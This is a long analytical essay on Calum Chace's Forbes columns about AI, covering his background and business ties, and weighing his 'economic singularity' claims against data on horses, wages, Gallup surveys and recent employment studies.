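# Calum Chace's Forbes columns on artificial intelligence and its social impact

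## Who Calum Chace is and how the columns relate to his books

Calum Chace (born 1959) is an English writer and speaker on artificial intelligence (AI). He writes columns for the website of Forbes, the American business magazine, as an outside contributor, not a staff member. He argues that machines will eventually do almost everything people are now paid to do, that machine intelligence far beyond the human level is probably coming too, and that societies should be working out now how to live with both. More recently he has written about whether machines could be conscious. He made his arguments about jobs and superintelligence in his books first. He had published all the main ones by 2018, and his earliest firmly dated Forbes column came out in June 2020.

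### Business, books and Conscium

Chace studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, graduated in 1981 and spent two years as a journalist at the BBC before going into business. He worked in marketing, earned an MBA, spent about fifteen years in strategy consulting and ended his business career as a commercial director and chief executive. In 2012 he began writing and speaking about AI full time. None of his biographies lists a research post in economics or computer science, so his columns depend on general argument and other people's data.

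Chace's interest in AI came from science fiction. He told the interviewer Cocking, in *Can we survive AI*, that his reading had persuaded him that intelligent machines were inevitable but millennia away. In 1999 he read Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, and began to think they could arrive much sooner. He also thought Kurzweil was ignoring the possible downsides, "almost wilfully". Much of his later work shares Kurzweil's expectation of rapid progress but is more worried about the consequences.

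In 2024 Chace and four others founded Conscium, an AI safety company with Daniel Hulme as chief executive. According to the biography on Chace's website, the company aims to develop indicators of machine intelligence and scale up neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on how brains work). MWC Barcelona's conference profile, *Calum Chace*, also lists the possibility of machine consciousness among the company's subjects and names him as its chief marketing officer. In February 2025 Conscium published an open letter warning that AI systems might suffer if they became conscious. A month later its team launched PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, a non-profit whose podcast Chace co-hosts.

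He therefore has a commercial interest in one of the subjects he writes about. On 8 October 2025, Chace (2025) wrote in Forbes that "we are sorely in need of tests for artificial consciousness", which is close to what his company works on. In *Machine consciousness definitions implications risks*, a text on his site in which he answers questions for a New York think tank, he names Conscium in his second sentence. The copy of the Forbes column on the same site does not mention the company, though his author biography at Forbes may have done. His interest in the idea predates the company, since his first novel, ten years earlier, was already about a conscious machine. But a reader of the column would want to know that its author markets a firm in the field.

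Chace also works as a speaker, and his columns partly serve to promote that work. London Futurists, the podcast he co-hosts, credits him with over 150 talks in 20 countries within a decade. *Co-Founder of the Economic Singularity Foundation, Bestselling Author of 'Surviving AI'*, from the speakers' agency SpeakOut, advertises his "regular contributions to Forbes" to people who might book him.

### Two singularities, four books

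Chace organizes most of his writing about AI around two events. The technological singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans across the board, after which, according to the idea, nobody can predict the future. The economic singularity is the point when there are no paid jobs left for the vast majority of people. It would result from technological unemployment, which is lasting joblessness caused by machines taking over paid work. He separates the two because a machine might do every job without surpassing people at everything else, and he expects them to occur a few years apart.

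Chace (2025) traced the history of the word "singularity" in Forbes on 28 September. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where the normal rules stop working. John von Neumann, a computing pioneer, applied the term to human affairs in the 1950s, and Kurzweil later popularised it as a name for the arrival of superintelligence. Chace extended it to the end of paid work because he thought the event would be "sufficiently seismic" to deserve the name.

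That reason is rather loose, since plenty of seismic events are not singularities. Chace had given a better one years earlier in *Two Singularities*, a guest post for another futurist's blog. He wrote that capitalism and liberal democracy had served people very well for a couple of centuries, but that he was not convinced they would continue to after automation and found it very hard to see what should replace them. This is closer to the mathematical sense of the word, because the old rules fail and nobody knows the new ones.

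Chace says in the September column that he coined "economic singularity" a decade ago. His blog posts from late 2015 fit that date. In them he called this "the century of two singularities" and wrote of "what I call the Economic Singularity". The futurist David Wood also credits him with the term on his blog, dw2, but Wood is a colleague who did most of the organising for one of Chace's book launches, so he is not an independent source. This evidence does not rule out earlier use by someone else.

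The fear behind the term is older, as Chace has acknowledged. In a February 2020 book review, listed on *Calum Chace*, his profile on Thinkers360, a site for business commentators, he noted that the economist John Maynard Keynes had popularised "technological unemployment" in the 1930s. Some fifty years later, another economist, Wassily Leontief, warned that human jobs might disappear as horses' jobs had.

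Four of his books matter for the columns:

- *Pandora's Brain* (2014) is a thriller about a student who discovers that his dead father was involved in research that could lead to the first conscious machine.
- *Surviving AI* (2015) is a short non-fiction guide to both singularities, with most of its weight on superintelligence.
- *The Economic Singularity* (2016), whose subtitle he later changed, makes the case about jobs at length. Chace argues in it that most people will be unable to work for money within a few decades, and that an entirely new economic system will probably be necessary.
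- *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (2018) combines and updates the two non-fiction books before it, according to the conference biography Paris Fintech Forum's *Calum Chace*.

A sequel to the novel followed in 2021. A later book, *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness*, dates from Chace's time at Conscium. The bookseller Schweitzer Online names him in its listing alongside Ted Lappas, who works on AI at the advertising group WPP.

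### What "contributor" means at Forbes

Forbes opened its website to contributors in 2010. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2012), each contributor was an independent contractor with a blog, who thought up the pieces, wrote them, answered for their accuracy and built a readership. Forbes supplied the software and paid some of them. Talking Biz News quotes Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, who called contributors "barely vetted, unedited" and said there were almost 3,000 of them as of 2019. He said some received a few hundred dollars a month for a minimum number of pieces, with more if they beat traffic targets, and others got nothing. Chace's own terms with Forbes are unknown.

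Forbes saw it differently. Its then chief executive, Mike Perlis, told a publishing conference that the company was "very discerning, very picky" about who became a contributor, as reported in Digiday's *Why Forbes sees a platform approach building its brand, not diluting it*. That may well have been true, but choosing writers carefully doesn't mean checking their work. In a 2014 message that Postrel (2014) reproduced on her blog, Forbes told its contributors that it let the vast majority of them publish "without prior editorial review".

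A column blaming drunk female guests for the troubles of student fraternities prompted that message. Forbes took the column down within eight minutes and dropped the writer. The following year, it removed a contributor's interview with a women's rights leader without his consent, and he resigned, according to *Forbes.com Contributor Says He Resigned After His Sexism In Media Column Was Removed* (Strupp, 2015). Forbes exercised control in both cases, but only after publication.

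*Big Business* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023), the most recent detailed account, gives figures of two thousand or more contributors and about two hundred newsroom staff. In 2021 Forbes dropped one contributor, who had written over fifty articles, during what it called "a routine semiannual review". Police later arrested her over the laundering of stolen cryptocurrency. Forbes therefore had some periodic checking by 2021, but nothing like an editor reading each piece before it appears.

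This means that Forbes accepted Chace as a writer, but not that an editor checked his figures or agreed with his forecasts. Forbes may have become stricter since 2023, and it is unknown whether anyone there edited his 2025 columns.

### When he wrote there, and what

The date Chace began writing for Forbes is uncertain. An older version of his Wikipedia article, *Calum Chace*, calls him a Forbes contributor "as of 2019" and cites a Forbes page headed "Cognitive World", archived on 12 May 2019. Cognitive World is a think tank on the business use of AI, active since 2016, with its own section on Forbes. It says its members and contributors have published over a thousand articles there, and its page *Calum Chace* lists him as a member.

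He was connected with the group by May 2017, when *Cognitive World's First e-Feature on AI* (Sinur, 2017) relayed the announcement of a collection of articles by Chace and others. The announcement does not mention Forbes. He was writing for Forbes by May 2019, probably through this group, but his start date is not known more precisely. If he joined that way, the think tank may have had a larger role in choosing him than Forbes's editors did.

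Thirteen columns have both a date and a link to Forbes:

| Date | Column | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | *Artificial Intelligence, & Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism* | How everyone can benefit from the automation of knowledge work |
| 22 June 2020 | *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On Influencer Marketing* | Why marketers must both use AI and defeat it |
| 30 June 2020 | *Thucydides And The Dragon* | Rivalry between the United States and China |
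| 3 August 2020 | Review of *False Alarm* by Bjorn Lomborg | Optimism about AI and fears about global warming |
| 10 August 2020 | *The Impact Of AI On Call Centres* | Why employment there had risen, and might not go on rising |
| 18 August 2020 | Review of *The Price of Tomorrow* by Jeff Booth | Technological unemployment and global debt |
| 24 August 2020 | *The Impact of AI on Journalism* | News articles written by machines |
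| 31 August 2020 | *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Workspaces* | Office property |
| 27 January 2022 | *AI And Optimism* | The investor Jim Mellon and the longevity industry |
| 25 February 2022 | *First Wholly AI-Developed Drug Enters Phase 1 Trials* | A clinical trial by Insilico Medicine |
| 28 September 2025 | On the "five As" of the economic singularity | Five misapprehensions about the end of paid work |
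| 8 October 2025 | *A test for consciousness, not intelligence* | The Turing Test at 75 |
| 13 November 2025 | *The Road to Superintelligence* | Opens with why radiologists still have jobs |

The first ten columns come from Thinkers360, which marks each as an import from forbes.com. Roush (2020), in *How the FT is using AI for journalism*, quoted Chace's Forbes column on journalism on 24 August 2020, the same date the Thinkers360 profile gives for it. This match is some reason to trust the other nine. Chace republished the last three on his own website and noted when each first appeared in Forbes. One of these is *The Road to Superintelligence* (Chace, 2025).

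The real total is almost certainly higher. The list has nothing from 2019, when Chace was already a contributor, and nothing between February 2022 and September 2025. He may have stopped writing for Forbes in those years, or the profile may have stopped importing his columns.

Thinkers360 gives only a title, a date and about a sentence of summary for each of its ten columns, which is too little to follow the reasoning. Most of those ten seem to be book reviews or reports on a single trade. The other three columns, from autumn 2025, are essays on Chace's own themes, so an account of what he argues in Forbes has to rely mainly on them. The September column covers jobs and income, and the October one covers consciousness. None of the thirteen titles is about regulation. His books, blog articles and talks are the sources for his views on regulation and for much of what he thinks about controlling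 a superintelligence.

### The horses, twice

The September column shows how Chace reuses material. To answer economists who point out that automation has never caused lasting mass unemployment, he uses the example of working horses. He writes that 22 million horses worked in the United States in 1915 and that the country has two million today. He calls this "unbridled technological unemployment".

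Chace had made the same joke in *The Four Cs*, a 2023 article on his website about the dangers of advanced AI. He gave the number there as 21.5 million and followed it with the same apology and pun. He then made the same argument that if the past were a reliable guide to the future, people would not be able to fly. He referred readers to *The Economic Singularity* for an account of how to turn the change to our advantage. The comparison, which may not prove anything about people, goes back at least to Leontief, whom Chace credited in his 2020 review but not in either of these texts.

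The book's central claim also reappears in the column almost unchanged. Introducing *The Economic Singularity* in July 2016, Chace (2016) wrote that machines would do anything people can do for money "cheaper, faster and better". In the 2025 column, he writes that they will do it "cheaper, better, and faster". Objections to the book's main argument therefore usually apply to the column too, and repeating the argument over nine years adds no evidence for it. The column adds newer material, including a 2024 Gallup survey of workers and the remark that the heads of the leading AI companies have suggested the economic singularity might arrive this decade. Chace thinks that is too soon and calls 2040 "a very reasonable possibility".

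## The argument that machines will end paid work

Chace built the September 2025 column around five "misapprehensions" about the economic singularity, each with a name beginning with A. The two about the end of jobs are "Automation," on whether machines could ever leave most people without paid work, and "Avalanche," on how quickly that would happen.

### From muscle to thinking

Economists usually answer fears about automation in two ways. They point out that centuries of it have never caused lasting mass unemployment. They also warn against the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work to share out. Chace accepts most of this and argues from there:

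1. Automation has created jobs up to now. A more efficient process creates wealth, people spend it, and the spending creates new jobs.
2. Most of that automation was mechanisation, in which machines replaced the muscle power of people and animals. AI brings cognitive automation, in which machines replace human knowledge work, so the past is a poor guide.
3. Demand is elastic, so an economy that automates one job expands and creates others. But people need not be the ones who do the new jobs. Machines could do those too.
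4. Machines are getting better at paid work very fast and people hardly at all. One day machines will do everything that people do for money, and do it more cheaply.

He names two things that could prevent this. People might stop improving the machines, which he rules out because the incentives to continue are too strong. Or there might be a "silicon ceiling" beyond which machines cannot improve, a possibility he leaves open. He suggests 2040 rather than this decade because human inertia limits how much work gets automated.

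His reply to the lump of labour argument is sound but limited. The fallacy concerns how much work there is, whereas Chace asks who will do it. The economist Anton Korinek makes the same point in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. He says intelligent machines would learn any new job and do it more efficiently than people, leaving "nothing to switch to".

In 2016 Chace gave a different reply. He wrote that 80% of the job categories in US labour statistics already existed in 1900, and that 90% of Americans worked in jobs that existed then, so economies do not invent many new kinds of work. If those figures are right, they also support the opposing view. Millions of people left farming during the twentieth century, and most of them or their children must have found work in occupations that already existed, so an economy can apparently keep people employed without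 inventing many new ones. The 2025 column does not include the figures.

He has also become more confident. In 2016 he said of the economists' view that "the truth is, we just don't know yet". By 2025 he was saying that the economists were "almost certainly wrong about the future". According to the notes to a 2026 episode of the podcast Future Around & Find Out, he considers full automation inevitable.

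### What happened to the horses

Chace's one example of lasting technological unemployment is the American horse, whose numbers he puts at 22 million in 1915 and two million now.

The first number is close to an official one. A 1944 newspaper item, *Horses*, gives 21,431,000 horses on farms at the beginning of 1915, when the decline began. Not all of them can have been working, since the 1900 census, which Roberts reprinted in *The Horse*, lists 13% of the country's horses as too young for work. The US Department of Agriculture's *2022 Census of Agriculture* counted 2.4 million horses and ponies, but only those on farms. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* gives an industry figure almost three times as high.

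| Year | Horses in the US | Which horses |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.2 million | All, including 2.8 million too young for work |
| 1915 | 21.4 million | On farms |
| 1944 | 9.3 million | On farms |
| 2022 | 2.4 million | On farms, including ponies |
| 2023 | 6.65 million | All (industry figure) |

The number of horses on farms, then, fell by 89%, but the fall for the whole country was smaller. If about one in eight horses lived off farms in 1915, as in 1900, the country had roughly 25 million in all, and the drop to 6.65 million is about 73%. Chace's numbers fit farms but overstate the national decline, though most of the horses disappeared by either measure.

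Horses were replaced because machines were cheaper. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in the American South in which tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules. The analogy shows that a cheaper machine can permanently destroy the demand for a kind of labour while the economy grows. But horses could supply only muscle. When machines took over muscle work, people could move to work that needed thinking. The comparison applies to people only if machines also take over the thinking and leave people no other work, which is what Chace is trying to prove.

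The horses that remain also complicate the comparison with human workers. According to the American Horse Council, traditional work horses have a total economic impact of $6.4 billion a year, while racing, recreation and competition each have an impact of over $36 billion. Most of the horse economy is now in activities where a machine would defeat the purpose because the customer wants a horse. People may keep some jobs for the same reason, though the example of horses suggests there might not be many.

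### What a machine costs

Chace's conclusion depends on machines doing everything "cheaper, better, and faster" than people, and especially on "cheaper". According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, employing someone who is worse at every task can still be profitable, as long as the better worker's time is worth more elsewhere.

Suppose a machine rents for $1 an hour and makes 10 units of something in that hour. Each unit costs 10 cents. A person who makes 2 units an hour can then earn at most 20 cents an hour, because at any higher wage the employer would rent the machine. Now suppose that machines are scarce and drug companies will pay $100 an hour for them. The same machine still makes 10 units an hour, but each unit now costs $10, and the person can earn up to $20 an hour. The machine is five times as productive as the person in both cases. In general:

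highest possible wage = machine's hourly rent × (person's output per hour ÷ machine's output per hour)

Even machines that are better than people at everything would end paid work only if they were also cheap, and plentiful enough to stay cheap when everyone wants them. Chace cites Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which has made computing much cheaper. But the cost of renting a machine also depends on energy, on the cost of robots for physical work, and on how many other buyers want to use it. He doesn't discuss any of these as limits on the argument.

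Korinek accepts that people might keep a comparative advantage in some niches, but warns that very cheap AI labour could push wages there below what anyone can live on. Readers of the economics blog Econlib (2019) argued over a similar case. One said that automation also lowers prices, so workers can afford to accept less. Another replied that no driver could accept little enough. If a self-driving truck costs $10,000 more than an ordinary one and lasts 10,000 hours, replacing the driver costs $1 an hour. The point about prices holds for whatever machines make cheaply, but less well for land and housing. A minimum wage would also leave unemployed anyone whose work is worth only 20 cents an hour. Whether people end up jobless or working for almost nothing would therefore depend partly on the law, and Chace considers only joblessness.

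### Hanson's review

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed *The Economic Singularity* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks machines will eventually take most jobs, probably after centuries, so he and Chace disagree mainly about the timing. He complained that Chace's main evidence for "this time is different" was impressive demonstrations, and that people had given the same reason in every earlier automation boom.

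Chace had asked readers to accept that machines can in principle do the mental and manual tasks in our jobs, that they are approaching or overtaking our ability to handle images and language, and that they are improving exponentially. Hanson replied that all three premises could have been true for centuries and could stay true for centuries more, since exponential progress in technology is compatible with a fairly constant rate of job losses. A reader added that "exponential" means little without a doubling time. The American stock market, for example, has grown exponentially for over a hundred years, but at less than 10% a year. The same objection applies to the 2025 column, in which Chace says machines are improving at a "faster-than-exponential rate" but doesn't say how he measures it.

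Chace had relied on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2015 prediction that machines would show common sense within a decade. Hanson also offered to bet $5,000 against Chace's $100 that they would not reach the full human level in that time. Chace doesn't seem to have taken the bet or replied to the review, although his book had praised betting on job losses as a way to improve forecasts. The two never agreed on a test for common sense, so it is hard to say now who would have won.

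The objection about demonstrations was a good one against the book, where Chace himself wrote that the major applications were "still waiting in the wings". It is weaker now. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms for the Banque de France, the central bank, and found that 67% of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI. The column also gives a better reason than demonstrations to expect a break with the past, which is that automation is moving from physical to mental work. But this break is less sharp than Chace makes it sound, since calculators and spreadsheets took over a lot of mental work without ending office work.

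Chace's book predicts that mass unemployment will make demand collapse, because people will have lost their wages, and that the contraction will force governments to act. Hanson also objected to this prediction, arguing that markets can do fine as long as average demand keeps growing, even if the typical person's spending falls. This reassurance is bleak, because without a collapse in demand, one of the pressures that Chace expects to bring about a solution would be missing.

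### Why he expects a collapse

Chace argues that as long as there are some paid jobs that only people can do, demand will move to those jobs and almost everyone will find work in them, although people will have to change jobs faster and faster. When machines learn to do the last of these jobs, he argues, the economy will go from full employment to full unemployment "much faster than we imagine". Most people who worry about automation expect it to take one profession after another, with unemployment rising over several years, which Chace considers another instance of the lump of labour fallacy.

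Chace's argument is clever because it uses the economists' own argument to predict a disaster. But it only works if people who lose one job can do the ones that are left. If the last human-only jobs are in, say, surgery and plumbing, a redundant cashier can't easily switch, and unemployment will rise or wages will fall long before paid work ends. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that fast-improving AI might end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". The job market would then worsen over some years, which is the picture Chace rejects.

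The wage example also suggests a slower decline. If the rent for a machine falls from $100 an hour to $10 and then to $1, the most the worker can earn falls from $20 to $2 to 20 cents. Jobs would stop being worth doing at different times for workers with different skills. Paid work would collapse suddenly only if the price of machines fell suddenly across most kinds of work.

Chace puts the economic singularity around 2040 and not in this decade because people and organisations are slow to automate. The same slowness should also stretch out the collapse, since employers will not all install a machine as soon as it can do the last human job. American farms took decades to replace their horses and mules. According to Csorba, the number of these animals fell by 44% between 1920 and 1940, by 46% in the 1940s and by more than 57% from 1950 to 1958. The decline accelerated, much as Chace would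 predict, but it still took almost four decades. In 1956 about a third of farms were still using horses or mules, most of them for fewer than ten days a year.

Inertia might give way suddenly because software spreads faster than tractors, and because a company that keeps human staff might go bankrupt if its competitors pay almost nothing for labour, but Chace doesn't offer these reasons in the column. Firms that adopt AI also don't necessarily replace workers with it. Of the French firms already using generative AI, only 31% told Genre and Parpais that they had seen productivity gains, and 38% of firms gave a lack of uses for it as the main obstacle to using more. Inertia of that kind could well delay Chace's date, and it is hard to see why it would disappear at the end.

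### Payrolls and forecasts

If Chace is right about the avalanche, employment will stay high until shortly before paid work ends. High employment in 2026 is therefore not evidence against his forecast, and it would not be in 2035 either. This makes the forecast hard to test in advance, though recent data bear on parts of it.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best American evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. The researchers see no economy-wide loss of jobs.

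Young workers did worse. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

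This fits Chace's claim that AI can replace thinking, at least the kind people learn from textbooks. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, and they make no forecast. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

France looks similar. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, while firms that use AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). After November 2022, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and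 by 7.5% in the least exposed, and the gap narrows with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at about 75,000 hires a year.

One French result counts against Chace's prediction that people will change jobs faster and faster as the end of paid work approaches. Le Monde Informatique reports that the number of young people leaving permanent jobs fell by 23% in the occupations most exposed to AI, against 6% in the least exposed. Three or four years is a short time, and people may simply be holding on to the jobs they have, but this is one of the few predictions in "Avalanche" that anyone can check before 2040. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) still considers the overall effect on employment uncertain, because AI both replaces workers and raises productivity, which can increase the demand for them.

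There are only forecasts for the date itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning an AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date for superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% gives roughly a one in five chance by 2039, although medians don't combine exactly.

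That probability is for something much weaker than the economic singularity. The definition leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the person it outperforms, a price at which most employers would keep the person. The panel's forecast therefore suggests that 2040 is early for the economic singularity. But the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. Its experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A model from the AI company Anthropic had already reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

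*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, comes closer to Chace's question. The experts it surveyed expected that even if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. They disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it would arrive, whereas Chace spends most of "Automation" on how fast the machines are improving.

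## Meaning and income in a world without jobs

The other three misapprehensions in the September 2025 column concern life after jobs disappear. In "Aims," Chace considers where people would find meaning. In "Awesome," he argues that a jobless world could be a very good one, and in "Abundance," he asks how people would pay for things, which he thinks is the hard part.

### What Gallup asked

When people first take the idea of a jobless future seriously, Chace writes, they usually ask how they will find meaning without work. He finds this odd, because he thinks most people get meaning from family, friends, beliefs and hobbies. He says a 2024 Gallup survey of 128,000 people worldwide supports this, with only 20% reporting "meaningful connection" in their jobs. He adds that people who think hard about the economic singularity tend to belong to that 20%, which would explain why the loss of meaning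 worries them so much.

Neither of the two annual reports Gallup published before the column quite matches this. Gallup's *State of the Global Workplace* (2025) gives the results for 2024, but it had far more respondents. The figure of 128,000 fits the previous edition, *State of the Global Workplace* (2024), but its results are for 2023.

| | Employees surveyed | Engaged at work | Lonely for much of the previous day |
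|---|---|---|---|
| Chace's column, "2024" | 128,000 | 20%, as "meaningful connection" | not given |
| Gallup, results for 2023 | 128,278 | 23% | 20% |
| Gallup, results for 2024 | 227,347 | 21% | 22% |

Chace may have combined the sample size from one report with a rounded result from the next. He may also have used the 20% figure for loneliness, a headline finding of the 2024 edition. Gallup's *Global Employee Engagement Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020* (2026) reports that engagement later fell to 20%, but it was published just over six months after the column.

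The numerical error is small. The bigger problem is that Gallup was measuring engagement rather than meaning. It asks employees how strongly they agree with twelve statements, such as that they have the right equipment, that someone at work cares about them, and that they have a best friend there. Only one statement, that the mission or purpose of the company makes them feel their job is important, comes close to meaning, and none is about whether the job gives meaning to their life. A nurse could find her work deeply meaningful and still score badly because of a poor manager and broken equipment.

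Gallup attributes 70% of team engagement to the manager and says that about 70% of staff are engaged at some organisations. If engagement did measure meaning, these figures would suggest that most people could find meaning in their jobs under better managers, which is nearly the opposite of Chace's point.

The same surveys contain better evidence for him. Gallup found that only 15% of employees in Finland were engaged in the three years to 2023, but 83% were "thriving", the highest share in Europe. (Gallup counts people as thriving if they rate their present life at least 7 out of 10 and the life they expect in five years at least 8.) In the United States, 33% were engaged and 53% thriving. A country can evidently do well when most of its workers aren't engaged in their jobs, though the Finns surveyed all had jobs and were paid for them.

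### Aristocrats, retirees and children

Gallup found that 32% of unemployed people in 2023 said they had been lonely for much of the previous day, compared with 20% of those in work, and there was a gap at all ages. But employees who were "actively disengaged", meaning resentful and working against their employer, did as badly as the unemployed or worse on stress, anger, worry and loneliness, so a bad job can be as hard on people as having none. These comparisons don't establish causation, since lonely people may find it harder to get work. They also don't separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing its pay.

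In an interview for The Talent Time Machine, a podcast for recruitment executives, Chace said jobs give people structure, a reason to get out of bed, and an answer when someone at a party asks what they do. But he doesn't think any of this requires an employer. He distinguishes jobs, which people do for pay, from work, which they might do for fun, so someone who spends twenty years building Notre-Dame out of matchsticks is working but doesn't have a job.

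In the column, Chace argues that three groups "prove conclusively" that a meaningful life doesn't require a job. He says that for centuries aristocrats mostly had no jobs and enjoyed the best lives available. He also points to comfortably-off retired people, most of whom keep busy and wouldn't want a job, despite having had the worst possible training for leisure. His third group is children, who he says find meaning everywhere.

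These examples show that some people can live well without a job, but all three groups have another source of support. Aristocrats had land and servants, comfortable retirees have pensions or savings, and children have parents. They also have an accepted place in society. People don't think less of a child for not earning, and a retired person can usually look back on a career. An aristocrat's position depended partly on most other people not being aristocrats, so not everybody can share it.

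A redundant worker of 40 with a mortgage has neither the income nor the accepted role. Dambisa Moyo, an economist and member of the House of Lords, offers a closer comparison. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes her as saying that many countries already have "a lot of young men who are doing nothing", and not in a way that anyone would want.

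Chace could fairly reply that he treats income as a separate problem, and that joblessness would be less shameful if nearly everyone were jobless. That seems right, but it makes his answer about meaning depend on his answer about income. His own retirement doesn't settle much either. He told the podcast that he was "not very good at retiring", partly because he doesn't play golf. He took up AI as a hobby instead and ended up giving talks for a living.

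### A second Renaissance

If the money can be found, Chace expects most people to be better off. They could spend their days playing, learning, travelling and working on projects they choose, and education could become "vacational, not vocational". Some people will get bored and turn to drink or drugs, he writes, and many others might use their free time to help them. He uses the writer Kevin Kelly's word "protopia", rather than "utopia", for a world that is mostly very good and improves a little every day.

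History gives this some support. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, told Lichtenberg that annual working hours in America had fallen from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800, without unemployment rising to match. Work took up about 30% of a person's life then and takes up about 10% now. Tabarrok also points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week involve the same number of hours:

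60% of people × 5 days = 100% of people × 3 days

The first sounds like a disaster and the second like a holiday because the work and the pay are shared out differently. The philosopher Stephen Cave, whom Lichtenberg also cites, warns against the "presentist fallacy" of assuming that today's jobs are the best standard for judging what people find meaningful.

But the fall in hours since 1870 took a century and a half, and people kept their wages throughout. In the podcast interview, Chace instead predicted that "we all work like crazy" until the tipping point, after which the jobs disappear within a few months, so people would get no gradual practice at leisure. Lichtenberg reports that companies are filling the hours AI saves with more work, which fits the first half of that forecast. One technology chief said his eight-hour tasks now took two, which meant he could get twenty hours of work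 done. If Chace is right that jobs will disappear so suddenly, the adjustment he describes in "Awesome" would be harder than anything in Tabarrok's figures.

### Who should own the machines

The most familiar proposal for replacing wages is universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment of the same amount to everyone. Chace objects to two of the three words. He objects to "universal" because needs differ, and a single mother with a disabled child needs more than a young person starting out. He also objects to "basic" because an economy in which machines do all the work would be very rich and should give people much more than subsistence.

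The second objection is mostly about the amount. The first is weaker than it looks, since a government could pay everyone the same sum and add to it for disability or children. Chace also doesn't mention that if everyone were paid strictly according to need in a world without wages, whoever assessed those needs would control nearly everyone's whole income.

Chace accepts the idea behind universal basic income (UBI), which is massive redistribution from the owners of the machines to everyone else. An online biography lists a generous form of UBI among the policies he favours. This fairly describes the size of the payment he wants, but omits his view that it should vary. In an earlier article with the same title as his book, he was more favourable to the term. He agreed that the goal was a future of "radical abundance" with a UBI for everyone, and doubted only that the transition would go smoothly.

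Chace considers two ways to pay for a generous income for everyone on the planet. Governments could nationalise the machines, but he says that wholly socialised economies have performed badly, and that a global body would have to own the machines so that a few countries didn't keep the benefits. He prefers the second option, which is to leave the machines in the hands of "oligarchs" who would pay enough tax to fund the income.

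Taxation doesn't solve the international problem, though. If most of the owners live in a few countries, someone must make those countries collect the money and send it abroad. That is hardly easier than setting up a global owner, but Chace counts the international problem only against nationalisation. The tax would also have to be ready early, because governments now raise much of their revenue from wages, and in an avalanche this revenue would vanish in the same few months that everyone needed support.

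### Whether owners need customers

Chace gives one reason the owners might agree to such a tax. If they instead retreated to fortified islands while everyone else starved, their machines would be useless "because they would have no customers left".

This has some force in the short run. A company that makes cheap shoes for a billion people loses most of its value if those people have no money, so its owners might well support payments that let them keep buying. But customers are useful to an owner only because they give him something he wants in return. Suppose he pays $100 in tax, the government passes it to people without jobs, and they spend it on his shoes. He gets his $100 back, but he has in effect given away the shoes, along with the leather and machine time that went into them.

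Today an owner needs other people's money to buy what other people make. If machines make everything, he can have his own machines produce his food, build his house and treat his illnesses. He can trade with other owners for anything he lacks, such as exchanging copper from his mine for chips. A small economy of owners could be very rich without a mass market. Hanson's objection that markets need only average demand to keep growing supports this conclusion. Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, describes a scenario in which AIs do the consuming as well as the work, a small elite lives in luxury, and the rest of humanity is "simply not needed".

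Fear might be a better motive for sharing. In dw2's *Disbelieve?* (2024), an essay on responding to the economic singularity, David Wood warns people who hope to be among the few winners that those left behind may turn to crime or terrorism. The winners could then end up rich but in a bitter surveillance state. This gives owners a selfish reason to pay, at least while other people can threaten them. If machines also did the policing, that reason would weaken too.

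Without redistribution, a person's position might depend permanently on what they owned when the jobs ended. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. A person who starts with nothing still has nothing. At 20% a year, people who start with $1,000 and $1 million both get rich eventually, but the second always has a thousand times as much as the first.

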